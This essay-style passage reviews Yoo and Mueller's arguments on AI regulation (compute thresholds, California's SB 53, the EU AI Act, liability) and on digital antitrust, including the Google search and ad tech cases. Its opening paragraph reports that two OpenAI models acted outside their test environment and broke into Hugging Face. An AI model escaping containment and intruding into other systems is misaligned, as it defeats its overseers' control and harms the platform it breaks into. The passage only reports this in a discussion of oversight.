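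OpenAI confirmed that in July two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He argued that the EU's AI Office should use its powers more actively instead of waiting for companies to come forward.

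Yoo's argument about the AI stack depends on customers demanding information from their suppliers. A developer that keeps a model for its own use has no such customer, but the EU's law may still apply to it, as Andrš explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).

### Do statutes go out of date too quickly?

Mueller and Yoo's main example is the compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set the threshold at 10²⁶. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less training. Mueller and Yoo agree with several commentators that R1 would have made SB 1047's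 threshold obsolete before it took effect.

DeepSeek's published figures support part of this. They imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for R1's base model, roughly a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. A law that used either threshold to cover every model as capable as R1 would have missed it. But R1 caught up with existing models. It did not show that a small training run could produce a more capable model than the largest runs do, and a legislature worried about new dangers has good reason to watch the largest runs first.

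California took that approach eight months after R1 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The act again sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By January 2027 and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

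In Europe, the threshold has become outdated in the opposite direction. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Act already lets the Commission change the threshold without a new statute, so Mueller and Yoo are right that a flexible law can still be slow in practice.

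SB 53's threshold only determines which developers have duties under the law, so an outdated threshold does not make those duties outdated. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and explain how it uses national and international standards. They must then follow the plan, and the state can fine them if they do not. This is close to the role Mueller and Yoo give government, which is to enforce firms' promises, but SB 53 also requires firms to make them.

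### Can liability deter a catastrophe?

If few rules apply in advance, more depends on lawsuits after harm occurs. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026), Gus Hurwitz, academic director of Yoo's center, and Yike Lu surveyed reported American cases to see how courts use standards. They found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to lose a case. They expect AI standards to carry less weight than older ones, because the AI standards are arriving before there is much experience of accidents.

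This fits Mueller and Yoo's modest claim that following a standard can help show that a firm was careful. It also weakens the reward for following one. A European company that meets an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act, while an American company gains only some evidence to show a jury. But American firms also have a reason to do more than a weak standard requires, because a court need not accept it as sufficient.

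Liability works best when the company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend $200 million to remove the risk, although the benefit to society would be fifty times the cost. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell treated this problem as a reason to set rules in advance. He also thought that companies often understand their own risks better than regulators do, which favours liability. Mueller and Yoo make a similar point.

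Neither *Taking Standards Seriously* nor Yoo's 2026 essay explains how to handle harms too large to compensate or reverse. The essay mentions catastrophic risk once, when it describes SB 53's requirement that developers share summaries of their assessments. *Taking Standards Seriously* comes closest when Mueller and Yoo discuss timing. They acknowledge that waiting for proven methods may expose the public to avoidable danger, but reply that an untested standard may give only an illusion of safety. Their warning about what a rule should contain is sound, but it does not show that liability would deter a disaster.

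SB 53 does address such harms, which it defines to include an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. But its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A binding law can also deter too little if its penalties are small.

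### Have governments turned from harm to growth?

In his 2026 essay, Yoo argues that governments have shifted their attention from AI's harms to its economic benefits. In the United States, President Trump replaced President Biden's executive order on AI with one aimed at removing barriers to innovation. Yoo calls this a return to the policy of Trump's first term, and cites his 2024 paper with Mueller on the years between, *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Regulation During the Biden Administration*. Britain proposed temporarily relaxing some rules so firms could test products. Australia dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails in favour of existing law.

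For Europe, Yoo relied on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which criticised the burden of regulation, and on the Digital Omnibus, then a proposal to loosen the EU's digital rules. In May 2026 the EU adopted the part on AI, which postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and concluded that the EU had only gained time.

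The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect this month. The Commission has begun to use its new powers, and on 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. National authorities are further behind. By March, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as the point of contact.

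Yoo's account therefore fits Australia and the US federal government well. It describes Europe's politics and timetable better than its law, and California has added legal duties since 2025, so the essay's phrase "global sea change" overstates the shift.

A real shift of that kind would also pose a problem for Yoo. He and Mueller call the threat of regulation one of the strongest reasons for firms to adopt demanding standards. When a government promises to regulate AI only as a last resort, companies risk less by ignoring such standards.

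## Antitrust for digital platforms and AI firms, in the United States and abroad

American antitrust law allows a company to be large, or even a monopoly. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it forbids firms from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals instead of offering something better. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the authorities block mergers likely to reduce competition.

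Disputes over digital platforms often depend on barriers to entry, the disadvantages that keep newcomers out of a market. These barriers can include network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, and large stores of data about users. Yoo accepts that either might protect a dominant firm, but he wants authorities to prove that it does in each case.

### Data as a barrier to entry

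In *Big Data and Competition Law*, Yoo, Buchwald and Ketcham compare the current concern about data with the older idea of innovation markets. In the 1990s, American officials began to ask whether a merger could reduce competition in research, even if the two firms did not yet sell competing products. For example, two drug companies developing treatments for the same disease might drop one of them after merging. The idea won little acceptance because of problems in both the concept and its application.

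The three authors expect similar problems with data. Firms hold very different kinds of data and use them differently, so an authority would struggle to define a market for data or to say what share of it is too large. It would also have to show how concentration affects the products people buy and allow for improvements that come from combining data. The authors therefore reject any general presumption that a large store of data harms competition.

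Diminishing returns are one reason a data advantage may not last. Suppose a leading search engine handles 100 times as many queries as a newcomer. If the leader has seen a popular query a million times, the newcomer has seen it 10,000 times, which is plenty to learn which result people prefer. But if the leader has seen a rare query 100 times, the newcomer has seen it once. Data also loses value as it ages, so a newcomer can ignore stale data, but the firm with the most users also collects the most fresh data. Inaccurate data is worth less too, no matter how much of it a firm has.

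Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller modelled the more worrying case in *Competing with Big Data*, where data about users' behaviour makes it cheaper to improve a product, and a better product attracts more users. In the model, such markets move towards monopoly under "very mild conditions", and the winner can carry its advantage into a linked market that uses the same data.

The model fits search better than it fits AI models, whose developers train largely on text that customers did not generate by using the product. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) argues that fears of data monopolies in generative AI are overstated and that data alone is a poor basis for ex ante regulation.

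### How much an extra user is worth

The strength of a network effect depends on how fast a network's value grows with its size. Yoo (2020) compared several formulas for this growth in *Network Effects in Action*. The best known, Metcalfe's Law, is based on the number of possible links between users. A network of n users has (n² − n)/2 possible links, so four users have 6 and eight have 28. If every link is worth the same, a network with ten times as many users is worth about 100 times as much, and a small rival would have little chance of competing.

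Other formulas put the smaller rival at less of a disadvantage. Advertisers care how many people they can reach, not whether those people can reach one another, so an advertising network with ten times the users is worth ten times as much. A third formula, n log(n), is based on the assumption that some links matter far more than others. Under that formula, a network of one million users is worth 12 times as much as one of 100,000.

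Yoo had good reasons to doubt that all links in a network are equally valuable. One study he cited found that the average Facebook user exchanged personal messages with no more than four people a week. A newcomer can therefore start with a small group of users who value one another. The restaurant booking service OpenTable succeeded only after it concentrated on four cities. American Express handled more than a quarter of credit card transactions with 88 per cent fewer cardholders than Visa and MasterCard, because it pursued the most valuable customers.

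Network effects can also speed a leader's decline, since each person who leaves makes the network less useful to those who stay. Myspace and America Online both lost their early leads, but their declines are weaker evidence that a firm that has led a mature market for two decades could fall.

Researchers disagree about which formula is right. Metcalfe found that Facebook's value grew roughly as his law predicts, and a later study found the same for Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent. An analysis of 38 listed companies supported the third formula. Yoo concluded that authorities must measure the effect in each market.

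He also noted that the formal models in which network effects cause harm assume a dominant firm or a highly concentrated market. If five networks are the same size, each gains by connecting to the others and would lose customers if it refused, but a dominant network can gain by refusing. For this reason, the FCC made the telephone company MCI sell its internet backbone when WorldCom bought MCI in 1998. Google dominates general search, so Yoo's own reasoning gives authorities grounds to examine it closely.

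### Android and the reward for success

Some European scholars want competition law to deal with "ecosystems", groups of connected products under one powerful firm. In *Ecosystems in Competition Law*, Yoo (2025) objected that nobody has explained what the term adds to existing law on bundles and vertical integration. A firm can reach a central position in an ecosystem by excluding rivals or by serving customers better, and a rule based on the position alone would punish the firm in either case.

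He added that such a rule would discourage innovation. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one in five chance of earning $600 million. Its expected return is $120 million, so it is worth trying. If the winner can expect to lose $150 million through penalties and forced sharing, the expected return falls to $90 million and the project is no longer worth trying. But the same is true if a dominant firm's contracts halve a newcomer's chance of success, because the newcomer's expected return then falls to $60 million.

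Yoo thought rivals' struggles to build alternatives to Android, Google's phone operating system, might mean that Google had solved hard technical problems and deserved its position. Android is based on Linux, whose source code anyone may use. Amazon built its own version of Android, Fire OS. Samsung developed a rival system, Tizen, but gave up on using it in phones, and Huawei needed more than a decade to launch Harmony.

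Google's contracts suggest another explanation. To install Google's apps, manufacturers had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement. Edelman (2017) reported that it apparently barred them from selling any device with a modified version of Android. A manufacturer that sold one Fire OS phone would have lost Google's apps on all its other phones. When the European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018, it found that the agreements had stopped several large manufacturers from selling Fire OS devices. The EU's General Court largely upheld that decision in 2022. Fire OS is therefore poor evidence that the market was open.

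Yoo's better argument is that if every manufacturer changes Android, developers must test an app on many versions, and some apps will fail. Apple avoids this problem by not licensing its operating system to other manufacturers. In *Open Source, Modular Platforms, and the Challenge of Fragmentation*, Yoo (2016) warned that strict scrutiny of permissive systems could push their owners towards more restrictive ones. That risk is real, but a compatibility test for phones sold as Android would address it without controlling everything else a manufacturer makes.

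### Must platforms serve everyone?

A common carrier, such as a railway or telephone company, must serve everyone. Florida and Texas relied partly on this idea when they passed laws in 2021 limiting how social media companies remove posts. Yoo (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, argued that calling a company a common carrier does not reduce its free-speech rights. He rejected four tests for common carrier status that supporters of the laws had proposed, including monopoly power and public importance. In his view, the only legitimate test is whether a company offers to serve everyone without individual bargaining, and social media companies seem to fail it because they reserve the right to exclude users.

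Yoo acknowledged in *The First Amendment, Common Carriers, and Public Accommodations* (Yoo, 2021) that this approach gives companies substantial control over their legal status. A platform could avoid the duty by changing its terms of service, which makes the test a weak safeguard against a company with no close rival.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh defended a narrower duty in *The First Amendment and Treating Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. He thought the state could require platforms to host users' posts, just as the Supreme Court had let California require shopping malls to admit people handing out leaflets. When the Florida and Texas laws reached the Supreme Court, Yoo filed a 2023 brief supporting the platforms. In 2024 the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said the Constitution protects a platform's choices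 about what to show in its main feed. That supports Yoo's position on feeds and leaves more room for Volokh's argument about hosting.

### Power across the AI supply chain

Yoo's antitrust papers concern data and platforms. In his 2025 essay, he mentions the Google search ruling only to note how loosely the judge used the word "ecosystem", and he takes no position on AI chips, cloud partnerships or the remedies against Google. Others have addressed those subjects directly.

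Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, treat chips and cloud computing as layers of the AI stack too. They argue that in a competitive market, each layer would have several rivals and no firm would operate in more than one layer. In 2024, Nvidia supplied most of the processing power, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled the leading cloud platforms. Google also develops models and can distribute them to users through Android, which it owns.

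A firm with power in one layer can use it to gain an advantage in the next. For example, a cloud company that sells its own chatbot could charge a rival developer more for computing, or make its chatbot the default on phones it controls. The rival could lose users even if its model were better, and the cloud company would gain users whose data help it improve its chatbot.

Stucke and Ezrachi fear that courts will act only after such markets have tipped towards one firm. Competition officials admitted to them that they had made this mistake with search and social media. Their evidence includes Meta's shares, which rose more than 20 per cent shortly after senators promised new regulation in January 2024. Meta had also just reported strong profits, so the rise is weak evidence about regulation, and the length of the Google litigation better supports their concern.

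The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid this delay. The 2022 law sets duties in advance for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, and the Commission does not have to prove harm in each case. Gatekeepers may not favour their own products in search rankings, for example, and Google must share certain search data with rivals on fair terms. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, criticises the law for treating certain practices as automatically illegal when the largest platforms use them. Such a rule can forbid a practice that helps consumers, which is also Yoo's objection to a ban on paid priority.

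The act has not always been quick, either. Its duties took effect for Google in March 2024, but the Commission did not open proceedings to specify how Google must share search data until January 2026, according to Coniglio (2026), in *Comments to the European Commission*. Coniglio, who works for ITIF, thinks the proposed measures go further than the law requires and would harm consumers.

Yoo also objects that compulsory access deprives new platforms of natural backers, because businesses that dislike depending on a dominant platform lose their reason to support an alternative once the law gives them access to the dominant one. He accepts that compulsory access may make sense if nobody can realistically build an alternative, a condition that the American search case has made important.

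### The Google cases

The Department of Justice sued Google over search in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in August 2024. Google had paid phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, explained that these deals kept rivals from using the most efficient ways to reach users and from collecting the queries they needed to compete.

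That ruling is consistent with Yoo's view of liability, because Mehta relied on Google's conduct, not its size. It also shows that a court can use evidence about one market to establish that a lack of data holds rivals back.

The remedy was milder than the government wanted. Mehta refused to break up Google, and his final judgment of December 2025 set up a six-year framework, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Google must license some of its search data and results to rivals, but it can still pay to be the default. The antitrust site The Sling reported that Google also may not use its app store or maps to make phone makers install its Gemini AI app.

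Yoo's reasoning suggests that the remedy will lead rivals with access to Google's data to put less effort into building their own search indexes. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar at Penn, said in The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust Remedies After Google* that sharing the data could instead help them build larger ones. It is too early to tell which will happen, since both sides have appealed and are still arguing over what the order requires.

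Google wants the appeals court to overturn the search monopoly ruling, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported. The government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states that joined the case warned that Google could "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the case began.

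A second case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of that business. In an order made public in September 2026, she declined to break it up and instead told Google to open its technology to rivals, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that two judges had found Google guilty but left it with its competitive weapons. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

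American authorities have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* noted. In the third, against Meta, Judge James Boasberg found in November 2025 that the company did not have a monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. That decision supports Yoo's warning that network effects do not necessarily protect a market leader, but the search case supports his critics, because Google kept its illegal deals for more than a decade and rivals cannot recover the years they lost.

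### New AI developers

Hovenkamp said that AI was almost absent from the liability trial in the Google search case but played a big part in the decision not to break up the company. By then, ChatGPT and Perplexity had begun answering questions that people once typed into a search engine. A breakup designed in 2020 would not have accounted for them, which fits Yoo's view that experts are bad at predicting technology.

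The Department of Justice drew the opposite lesson and argued that Google would use its search advantage to stifle competition in generative AI. Mehta's restriction on bundling Gemini rests on proof of past misconduct, but it addresses part of the department's concern before Google has won the new market.

Entry into model development has been strong. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral became significant developers without owning a search engine or social network, as did DeepSeek in China. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, points to thousands of new startups and criticises regulators for considering pre-emptive action in so young a market. These entrants are good evidence that the older platforms' data did not keep newcomers out.

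It is weaker evidence about computing power and distribution. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, so the most successful newcomers depended on firms that also compete with them. A paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), where Yoo is an academic affiliate, defends such partnerships as a way for startups to get capital and infrastructure, and reports strong entry and falling prices. Even if both claims are true, the cloud companies could keep their power over supply, and prices may rise once the race for customers ends.

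Merger law lets authorities act early without new regulation. In 2022 Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm after the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it. But a large company can avoid a merger review by hiring a startup's staff and licensing its technology. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) reports that the commission now plans to examine how companies structure these deals, known as "acquihires". The case-by-case approach Yoo prefers works better if authorities can review such deals before the startup disappears.

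### Due process and China's Anti-Monopoly Law

Yoo has also studied how authorities decide antitrust cases. In *Due Process in Antitrust Enforcement* (2021), he, Thomas Fetzer, Shan Jiang and Yong Huang compared China, the European Union and the United States. They looked at whether a company learns what it is accused of, can see the evidence, has a neutral decision-maker and can appeal to a court.

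The American Justice Department must usually prove its case to an independent judge, as it did against Google. The European Commission investigates and decides cases itself, but it must send the company a written statement of its objections and let the company see the file. EU courts can annul its decision. China's market regulator also investigates and decides. Companies can respond to the accusations and ask for a hearing before a large fine, but they have weaker rights to see the evidence. A company must ask the regulator to reconsider a merger decision before suing to challenge it.

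China's market regulator began investigating the online retailer Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, less than four months later. Alibaba publicly accepted the penalty the same day. Stucke and Ezrachi's complaint that antitrust cases come too late hardly applies here, but the speed of the case left little opportunity to test the evidence.

Since then, a revised Chinese law on administrative penalties, which took effect in July 2021, has widened the right to a hearing. Amendments to the Anti-Monopoly Law, which took effect in August 2022, forbid dominant firms to use data, algorithms or platform rules to abuse their position. They also raise many fines, let the regulator multiply fines for the worst violations by up to five, and let it suspend the time limit on merger reviews. The amendments gave the regulator more power but did not move its decisions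 to an independent body.

A comparison of formal rights can miss how companies behave. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argued in *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021) that firms under investigation in China seldom challenge the regulator in court, partly because they will need its goodwill later. Their right of appeal gives them little protection if they are afraid to use it. Politics can also affect the timing of cases. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the Anti-Monopoly Law, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid.
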